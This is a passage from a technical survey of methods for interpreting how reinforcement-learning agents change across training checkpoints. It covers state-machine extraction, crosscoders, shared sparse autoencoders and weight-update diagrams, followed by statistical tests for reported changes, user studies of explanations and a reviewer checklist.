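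Chance events are harder to handle. On the lunar lander, minimising lowered the score from 204.9 to 147, and pruning left 230 decision points. In versions of the Atari games with added randomness, different episodes mostly passed through different states. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) allows for chance by learning a machine with probabilities on its transitions. The method clusters a robot's observations into symbols and groups histories that a recurrent network represents similarly. One of the learned machines had a transition back to an earlier state to retry a failed insertion. The method is mainly intended to build better robot policies, but it can also learn from recordings of an existing policy, which could be a checkpoint.

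### Matching states by behaviour

Koul et al. and Danesh et al. analysed the final policies of trained agents. If we extract a state machine from each checkpoint, state 3 in one machine may not correspond to state 3 in the next, because each new autoencoder assigns its codes arbitrarily. Reusing an old autoencoder can also fail, because the network's own coordinates drift during training. For example, the network may gradually shift from storing whether the agent has the key in one unit to storing it in another, while later layers compensate. The agent's behaviour would stay the same, but the old autoencoder would encode the new vectors incorrectly.

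One solution is to ignore the codes and match states by what the agent does from each one. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) explains the theory behind this, which uses Nerode equivalence. Two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation gives the same result after both. In the room with the key, seeing the middle cell once is equivalent to seeing it twice in a row, because the agent still has no key. Seeing the middle cell, then the corner, then the middle cell again is not equivalent to either, because the agent now goes east.

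Each group of equivalent histories corresponds to one state of the smallest possible machine, which is unique apart from the numbering of its states. Two checkpoints that respond identically to every input therefore have the same smallest machine. If the transition tables have gaps, however, there can be several equally small machines, so the same policy could produce different ones.

Exact matching is also too strict once behaviour has changed. If a later checkpoint acts differently in just one situation, none of the states that can lead to that situation will have an exact match. One could instead run both machines on the same test sequences from each pair of states, measure how often their actions agree, and pair the states that agree most.

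*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) uses a similar approach for language models. At each checkpoint it fits a separate sparse autoencoder, which describes the network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. It measures how strongly each pair of features from neighbouring checkpoints correlates on the same text, and chooses the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. But a one-to-one matching can't show that one feature has split into two. It also needs a minimum correlation to avoid pairing leftover features that have little in common.

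Matching by behaviour misses changes in memory that don't affect actions. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies recurrent networks that read 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s so far is odd. It merges two histories only when the network's hidden vectors for them have become indistinguishable. Suppose one checkpoint stores a different vector for every sequence and a later one stores only "odd" or "even". If both always answer correctly, they have the same two-state minimal machine, but merging by hidden vector gives the first checkpoint many more states.

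### Running two machines together

One can feed both machines the same inputs and record which states they are in at the same time, instead of matching states in advance.

Return to the room with the key. Checkpoint D goes west on its first attempt and east from then on, whatever it sees. Its state 1 means "first step" and its state 2 means "any later step". Checkpoint E has the two-state machine described earlier, which switches to east only after seeing the north-west corner. We give both a recording in which the first move west failed:

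| Step | Observation | D's state and move | E's state and move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Middle cell | 1, west | 1, west |
| 2 | Middle cell again | 2, east | 1, west |
| 3 | North-west corner | 2, east | 2, east |
| 4 | Middle cell | 2, east | 2, east |

D's state 2 occurs alongside both of E's states, so E distinguishes between situations that D treats alike. When no move fails, their states and actions always match. The first move fails in one episode in ten, so the recording needs enough episodes to include some failures.

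A program can compare two finite machines with complete tables by checking every pair of states that they can reach together. Machines with 8 and 12 states have at most 96 such pairs, so the check is quick. If the machines differ, the program can return the shortest sequence that separates them, which here is seeing the middle cell twice. Such a sequence is easy to understand and to test on the real agent.

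Some methods for extracting machines from networks use a similar search. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) builds on an algorithm that queries the network on chosen sequences, constructs a candidate machine and searches for a sequence on which the two disagree. Checking that a machine agrees with a network on all inputs is generally intractable, so a complete check of D against E covers only the extracted machines, both of which may omit something in the networks.

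Each machine's observation codes come from its own network, so both networks should receive the same raw observations. At least one checkpoint will also receive a history that it would not have produced. For example, D tried to go east at step 2, so it would not have been in the north-west corner at step 3.

### One dictionary of features for all checkpoints

The remaining approach is to describe every checkpoint with the same list of features, called a dictionary. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this for a language model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They pool activations (the outputs of the network's internal units) from the original model and its later checkpoints, and train one sparse autoencoder on them for each layer they study. Each autoencoder then stays fixed, so a feature is the same direction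 in the space of activations at every checkpoint, and its average strength can be compared across them.

Over 13 checkpoints, most of the change was in about ten features. The largest change in a feature's average strength was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, near the output. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned layout and symbols, such as breaks between steps, the marks around formulas, and arithmetic operators.

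Du and colleagues then added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activations. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so this short period of training had mainly taught the model to format answers it could already work out. In a longer run of 2,000 further steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so training can improve reasoning too.

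Fixed directions suit a model that training changes only slightly. If the coordinates drift further, the same feature may point in different directions at different checkpoints. A fixed dictionary could then show one feature fading and another growing even though the network's behaviour had not changed.

A crosscoder deals with this by giving each feature a separate direction at each checkpoint. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, use crosscoders to study how language models learn grammar. Let x_c be the activations of checkpoint c on a piece of text. The crosscoder calculates one list of feature strengths f from all the checkpoints together, then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from it:

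f = ReLU(Σ_c W_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = V_c f + d_c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_c and V_c and the constants b and d_c to minimise

Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖v_ci‖

where v_ci is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c. The first sum is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features inactive at any one time.

Bayazit and colleagues' main example compares checkpoints of the language model Pythia-1B after training on 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They chose these points because the model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then levelled off. The crosscoder had 16,384 features and was trained on activations from 400 million tokens. In most cases, replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions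 raised its prediction error (cross-entropy) by less than 0.2. The increase reached about 0.35 when the checkpoints differed greatly in the amount of training data, and more features were permanently inactive in those cases.

To find out which features matter for grammar, they estimate how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if they set a feature to zero. This is the feature's indirect effect (IE) at that checkpoint. Their measure, RelIE, then gives each checkpoint's share of the total:

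RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_c′ |IE_c′|

A feature that detected plural nouns for people, such as "students", had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at the three checkpoints, so it became important between 1 and 4 billion tokens. A detector for the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15. In general, detectors for particular fragments gave way to features for broader grammatical categories. New features kept appearing after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy barely changed.

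RelIE ignores the sign of an effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks equally important to both. It also ignores the size of effects, so a feature with tiny effects can have the same shares as one with large effects. Bayazit and colleagues reduce this second problem by looking only at features with large effects.

The penalty in the crosscoder's training can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one checkpoint. Suppose that a feature active with strength 1 would ideally contribute a vector of length 0.4 to the activations at an early checkpoint and 2 at a late one. If training minimises the squared error plus the learned length v, the late checkpoint gets a length of 1.5, which minimises (2 − v)² + v, and the early one gets 0, which minimises (0.4 − v)² + v. RelDec, an older measure, compares the learned lengths directly, so it would assign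 the feature entirely to the late checkpoint, although the early checkpoint's true share is 0.4/2.4 ≈ 17%.

Another limitation is that a crosscoder gives each feature a single strength on a given piece of text, shared by all checkpoints. If a feature starts to respond to different text at later checkpoints, the crosscoder can only represent the change as one feature fading and another emerging.

Bayazit and colleagues add that features from very early checkpoints are hard to interpret, that the results depend on the choice of checkpoints, and that people's descriptions of features are partly subjective. They estimate that training a crosscoder for three checkpoints of a model this size takes about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so covering dozens of checkpoints would take a lot of computing time.

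*Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares shared and separate dictionaries for the part of Pythia-160M that converts internal activity into next-token predictions. A dictionary fitted only to the last checkpoint failed on early ones. Fitting a separate dictionary to each of 32 checkpoints worked better, but it needed many more features active at once, and feature numbers did not correspond across checkpoints. Shared dictionaries, fitted to all the checkpoints, worked for both early and late ones with few active features, but needed many extra parameters.

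*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fits a sparse autoencoder to the activations from which a game-playing agent chooses its actions. It trains the autoencoder's features to predict the agent's action preferences as well as reconstruct the activations, so that they keep information relevant to behaviour. It then compares the features with human-defined concepts, such as which shape the agent selected. Training features to predict action preferences would also be useful in a dictionary for several checkpoints, because a feature that helps reconstruction may have little effect on what the agent does.

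### Displaying which weights change

In *REVEAL-IT*, Ao, Khan and colleagues (2024) look at the weights instead of the activations. They draw the policy network as a diagram with circles for units and lines for weights, where thicker lines mark larger updates. A second diagram marks the units that are active during testing. Their main example is an agent that does household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator. Its policy network has four layers of 64 units, and the published diagram shows only the eight connected units whose weights changed most.

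Two further networks analyse these diagrams. One predicts how much an update improves the agent's return on a training task. The other searches for a small set of weight changes that is enough to preserve this prediction. Ao and colleagues use the predicted improvements to decide which subtasks the agent should practise next. Early on, the agent practised finding and picking up objects more often, and later it moved on to cleaning and heating them.

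The diagrams showed that large updates overlapped more with the active units as training went on. Related subtasks, such as opening the microwave and taking an apple out of it, also changed some of the same parts of the network. Ao and colleagues interpret the growing overlap as evidence that their method captures the connection between training and performance, but there may be a simpler explanation. In the layers that use ReLU, a unit whose output is zero passes back no gradient, so updates concentrate on units that are active during training. The overlap would therefore tend to grow as training episodes become more like test episodes.

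The agent completed 80% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 4% for the standard algorithm PPO and 22% for the best vision-language model tested. On six standard control tasks with three learning algorithms, adding the method improved the score in 11 of 18 cases, while using 10% to 20% fewer training steps. These results suggest that the method can choose well what to practise, but the experiments did not test whether the highlighted weights explain the agent's behaviour. A thick line shows that a weight changed a lot, but not how that change affected what the agent does. To find out, one could restore the highlighted weights to their earlier values and see which behaviour disappears.

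### What remains to be tried on agents

Of the methods in this section, only Ao and colleagues' has been applied to successive versions of an agent during training. Du and colleagues studied checkpoints from reinforcement learning, but their model writes a single answer to each problem and does not act over many turns. Bayazit and colleagues applied crosscoders to checkpoints of language models that were learning to predict text. Finite-state extraction works on agents and could be applied to a series of checkpoints, but neither Koul and colleagues nor Danesh and colleagues tried this.

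For checkpoints close together in training, a simple first attempt would combine two of these methods. One could feed the same recorded observations to every checkpoint and train a single quantising autoencoder on all the resulting hidden vectors, as Du and colleagues do with their sparse autoencoder. One could then add the memory code as a column in the record of transitions and use Bewley and colleagues' method to look for contrasts in it as well as in the agent's position. Koul and colleagues' small tasks would be a good starting point, because the correct machine is known and one could check any change in the codes against it.

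## Checking that a reported change is real

Every method described so far will find some difference between two recordings, even if both come from the same checkpoint. A real difference can also mislead, because the fitted model may describe the agent badly, its boundaries may depend on which episodes were recorded, or the change may be specific to one training run. These problems show up in different ways, so each needs its own test.

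### Differences due to chance

Estimates of the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from data are too high on average, because estimates of entropy are too low. If you flip a fair coin twice, half the time you get two heads or two tails, and the estimated entropy is then zero. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives that, with c possible outcomes and N observations, the entropy estimate is too low by about (c − 1)/(2N).

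The JSD is the entropy of the pooled table minus the average entropy of the checkpoints' own tables. Each checkpoint supplies only part of the data, so its entropy estimate falls further short than the pooled one. If the modeller weights k checkpoints by their numbers of transitions, the bias in the JSD is

k(c − 1)/(2N) − (c − 1)/(2N) = (k − 1)(c − 1)/(2N)

where c is the number of kinds of transition that can occur and N is the total number of transitions. The earlier left-right example had 2 checkpoints, 4 kinds of transition and 200 transitions, which gives a bias of 3/400 = 0.0075. The measured JSD was 0.117, so chance explains little of it.

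With 750 checkpoints, 144 kinds of transition (every pairing of 12 regions) and 150,000 transitions, the bias is 749 × 143/300,000 ≈ 0.36. These counts are close to those of the maze study, in which 11 splits each gained more than 0.05, so the total JSD must be above 0.55. But 0.36 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because most pairs of regions in a maze do not touch, so transitions between them never occur. If only 20 kinds of transition were possible, the bias would be about 0.05.

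Chance also affects the two parts of the JSD unequally. With m regions, the bias is (k − 1)(m − 1)/(2N) for visitation and (k − 1)(c − m)/(2N) for conduct. In the calculation for 750 checkpoints, these are 0.03 and 0.33. Sparse data therefore tend to make the agent seem to have changed what it does in each region when only the sample has changed.

The search for time windows is less likely to report a change that isn't real. Bewley and colleagues write that splitting a window in which nothing changes has an expected gain of zero. With estimated probabilities, the same formula gives an average gain of about 0.0005 for the maze, which is still far below the penalty of 0.01. But the best of several hundred possible boundaries will gain more than the average one.

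One can subtract the estimated bias, as *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) does for mutual information, but this needs plenty of data. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied the standard correction, Miller-Madow, to neural networks. With plentiful data, it changed the estimates by 0.114 bits on average, less than they varied between random seeds. With sparse data, it subtracted 3.739 bits on average and gave negative amounts of information, which are impossible. A maze episode of at most 200 steps may well be too sparse. *Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* (2013) notes that the correction depends only on how many outcomes occur, not on how common each one is.

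### Shuffling the episodes

A permutation test does not need a formula for the bias. The analyst pools the episodes from all the checkpoints, randomly reassigns them so that each checkpoint keeps the same number, then refits the regions from scratch and records the JSD. If the original JSD is larger than those from all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. Refitting each time is essential because the algorithm chooses the best of hundreds of thresholds, which will look good even by chance. If the checkpoints ran from matched starting states, the analyst should shuffle only among episodes that share a starting state.

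The shuffle has to move whole episodes. Suppose someone records one checkpoint twice in the room with the pillar, for ten episodes each time. The agent takes the north route seven times in the first recording and four times in the second. Shuffling whole episodes produces a gap at least this large 37% of the time. But ten episodes contain 40 successful moves, and shuffling those individually produces such a gap only about 1% of the time, which would lead someone to report a change when the checkpoint was the same.

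This test does not work directly on the maze log. Each of the 750 policies ran for one episode, so shuffling whole episodes only renames the policies and leaves the JSD unchanged. With one episode per policy, the regions may also partly reflect where each episode happened to start. One remedy is to begin with 30 windows of 25 episodes and shuffle the episodes among them. The boundaries in time are easier to test, because the analyst can keep the regions, shuffle the order of the episodes and search for windows again.

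With enough data, even a trivial difference will pass a permutation test, so the comparison with checkpoints saved close together is still necessary.

### A model that fits badly

The analyst sets some episodes aside before fitting. For each transition in these held-out episodes, they compare the log-probability under the checkpoint's own table with that under a single table pooled from all checkpoints. In the left-right example, the checkpoints' own tables do better on the data used to fit them by 0.066 per transition, the value of the conduct term. The advantage should be slightly smaller on the held-out episodes. If it disappears, the separate tables have captured only noise.

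The comparison is fair only between models with the same regions. A model with one region predicts the next region perfectly and describes nothing.

Held-out episodes also give a better estimate of how large a change is. The algorithm puts boundaries where the contrast in its data is greatest, so estimates from the same data tend to exaggerate that contrast. It is safer to use half the episodes to choose the regions and the other half to calculate the probabilities.

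A model can pass this test and still be wrong about behaviour over several moves. For example, with the three regions found earlier and failed attempts left out, the model gives checkpoint A a 62% chance of staying in the west column on each move. It therefore predicts that A, starting from the south-west corner, will still be in the column 38% of the time after two moves and 23% of the time after three. In fact, A is there 80% of the time after two moves and never after three. The one-step probabilities match the data exactly, so the error shows up only in predictions of two or more steps. Splitting the column into its three cells corrects it.

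Anyone who reads a route from a chain of arrows, such as the lander's leftward drift through regions 10, 7 and 1, relies on these longer predictions. Counting the episodes that contain the whole sequence would show how often the lander actually took that path.

A policy tree can predict a network's actions well without using the same features as the network. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways to approximate a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, across 11 simulated settings and 67 datasets. No method was best on every measure, and in the classification simulations, ranking the methods by prediction did not identify the one that best matched the forest's use of variables. One way to check a policy tree is to change a feature that the tree ignores and see whether the network's action changes.

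### Boundaries that move

A boundary that depends on a few unusual episodes will move or disappear when someone refits the model. To test for this, the analyst draws episodes at random from the recording, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original. They refit the regions to this sample, repeat the process perhaps 100 times, and count how often each boundary reappears near its original position.

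In *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) measured how stable surrogate trees are. They compared four algorithms that fit a small linear model in each leaf, repeating each test 100 times on simulated data with 1,000 training cases. In one setting, the trees produced by the SLIM algorithm had between 2 and 14 leaves, but on test data they reproduced an average of 98% of the variance in the original model's predictions (R² = 0.98, standard deviation 0.006). Trees that fit almost equally well can therefore divide the input space very differently.

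SLIM tries every variable and threshold together, as the contrastive algorithm does. Two of the other algorithms, MOB and CTree, first choose a variable with a statistical test and then look for a threshold. Their trees tended to be more stable than SLIM's when the relationship was smooth. But when the data contained four sharply separated groups, SLIM found four leaves every time, while the number of leaves varied widely with MOB and CTree. By analogy, the contrastive algorithm's regions may be quite stable when they follow the walls of a maze, but a boundary between safe and dangerous descents of a lander may move from one refit to the next.

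Herbinger and colleagues compare two complete divisions using the Rand index, which is the share of all pairs of cases that both divisions put in the same region or both put in different regions. Suppose one tree puts 48 of 100 states to the left of a threshold, and another puts those 48 and five more on the left. The trees differ on every pair that combines one of the five states with one of the other 95. That is 475 of 4,950 pairs, so the index is 0.90.

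A high value means less when there are many regions, because most pairs are then in different regions by default. Two unrelated divisions into 12 equal regions would agree on (1/12)² + (11/12)² ≈ 85% of pairs. Herbinger and colleagues compare only trees with the same number of leaves. An analyst should also calculate the value expected by chance.

### One lucky run

More episodes from the same checkpoints cannot show whether another training run would have gone the same way. In the cheese-finding task described earlier, some agents skipped a stage that others went through. The only way to find out is to train again with different random seeds and treat each run as a single observation.

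Choosing the regions from some of the runs and measuring the change in the rest is simpler than fitting separate regions to each run, which would make the runs hard to compare. If all five remaining runs show the change, the true share of runs that would show it could still be as low as 55%, since five out of five would then happen about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If ten out of ten show it, the share could be as low as 74%.

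Repeated runs are particularly useful for checking a claim such as the lander's temporary preference for the left. If a preference for either side were equally likely in each run, six runs would all show the same preference only 3% of the time. Six matching runs would therefore suggest a cause in the simulator or the training method, while a mixture of left and right would suggest that the side is a matter of chance in each run.

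### The wrong cause

A region's transition probabilities can change because the agent acts differently there or because it arrives in different states. To find out which, one can start both checkpoints from the same states inside the region, with learning switched off.

In the room, running both checkpoints from each of the three cells in the west column would show that they behave differently only in the starting corner. There, one checkpoint goes north 80% of the time and the other 20%. Fifty runs of each checkpoint from that corner are plenty to detect this difference, because its standard error is only 0.08. Reliably telling 20% from 10% would take about 200 runs of each.

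The starting states should include ones that each checkpoint reaches on its own, since a difference may exist only in the part of the region that one of them visits. For a lander, the simulator must restore speed and angle as well as position. If the network has a memory, its contents must also match the situation, which can be done, for example, by replaying the observations that led there. The same test is also useful in a region where the model shows no change, because any difference between the checkpoints there is one that the model does not capture.

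### Evidence for the contrastive method

Bewley and colleagues' published evidence covers only a few of these points. Their algorithm beat random splits on the simulated walks, but because it searches for a high JSD, this shows only that the search works, not that the regions describe behaviour well. They do not mention scoring the regions on new walks. Each dataset contained 100 walks of 100 steps, so if 40 kinds of transition were possible, the bias alone would be about 0.2. An algorithm that searches for contrast benefits more from such chance differences than random splitting does. A fair comparison would score both methods on a second, newly generated set of walks.

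Bewley and colleagues expect the advantage over random splits to be far greater in practical applications, but they did not make the comparison for the maze or the lander, the two case studies that make up the rest of the evidence. In the lander study, the program placed no boundary in the period when the agent acted at random, which is the study's one check against a known answer. Bewley wrote in his 2024 thesis that thorough user evaluations in real-world domains, which would test whether the models help people, remained to be done.

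### Whether readers learn anything

Research on other explanations of reinforcement-learning agents suggests what such an evaluation should measure. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that asking people how well they understand an agent reveals only their opinions, and that studies should instead measure what people can do with an explanation.

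*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), a study of 100 people by Towers, Du and colleagues, supports this view. They trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a moment from a game, along with one of four kinds of explanation, and had to identify the agent's goal. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

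| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the screen that most affected the action | 22.5% |

With the reward forecasts, people did clearly better than chance for only one goal, losing a life, the only one with negative rewards. Their ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood the explanations did not correlate with their accuracy. With the descriptions of the next action, more confident answers were less accurate. The two explanations that covered more than one step did best, which is mildly encouraging for models of transitions, although Towers and colleagues did not test any.

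How an explanation presents a model also matters. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue task. For each decision, they extracted the tree's tests that led to the chosen action and had a language model turn them into a short explanation. They asked 29 people to predict the agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one.

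The odds of a correct prediction were 4.0 times as high with these explanations as with none, and 18.1 times as high as when people read the same tests in a fixed template. The two ratios imply that people predicted worse with the template than with no explanation. A tree can therefore be readable without being helpful. Rewriting it with a language model is also risky, because participants could not reliably spot false statements in the explanations.

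People can also use a model correctly without learning something true about the agent. In *ReShap* (2026), people work out an agent's action from a readable policy. This tests whether they can follow the policy, but if its fidelity to the original network is low, they could follow it perfectly and still be wrong about the network.

Any such study needs a control group, because people can learn a lot without a fitted model. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos made from successive checkpoints of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medicine across a table. After each clip, participants estimated how much of the task the robot had learned. Their estimates rose over training and reflected which robot was learning faster at each stage, as measured by reward. A contrastive model is therefore useful only if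 people learn something from it that they don't learn from such clips.

People also read more into the clips than was there. One participant thought the robot had split the room into quadrants and searched them in order. A table of transition probabilities might correct such impressions, and a study could test this.

*CausalXRL* (2026) uses a two-group design that would be easy to adapt to checkpoints. The control group sees the current and earlier states of a strategy game, while the other group sees the current state and a small causal model of the agent. Both groups predict the agent's plan from a list of options. In the adapted version, both groups could see the learning curve and some clips, but only one would also see the fitted model. Both could then predict which checkpoint would get stuck if someone left a crate in the south-east corner.

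*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) gave people a task closer to comparing checkpoints. Participants had to find the event that made simulated cars switch from normal driving to a second policy, such as one that tried to hit other cars. Only eight participants used a tool for searching the agent's behaviour, and only five watched highlight videos. Like the study of disagreement videos described earlier, this study did not use successive checkpoints of one training run.

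Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding test in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, but have not yet run it. A coding program based on a language model receives a faulty agent and one explanation method, and tries to repair the agent. The method's score is how well the agent performs afterwards. One planned fault is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes the agent settle for small rewards nearby. The program will also attempt the repairs without any explanation method. Rachum and colleagues consider this baseline important because in an earlier study, which used a language model to predict behaviour, none of the explanation methods did better than providing no explanation.

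### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can ask these questions about a reported change between checkpoints:

- Is the JSD larger than in at least 99 shuffles of whole episodes, with the regions refitted each time?
- Is the change larger than the differences among checkpoints saved close together?
- Do the checkpoints' own tables predict held-out episodes better than a pooled table does?
- If the claim concerns a route, do predictions several steps ahead match what the agent did?
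- Does the boundary behind the claim reappear in most refits on resampled episodes?
- How many training runs did the analyst check, and how many of them showed the change?
- Do the checkpoints still behave differently when they start from the same states in the region?
- If the report claims that the model helps people, did they predict behaviour better with it than with the learning curve and video clips alone?
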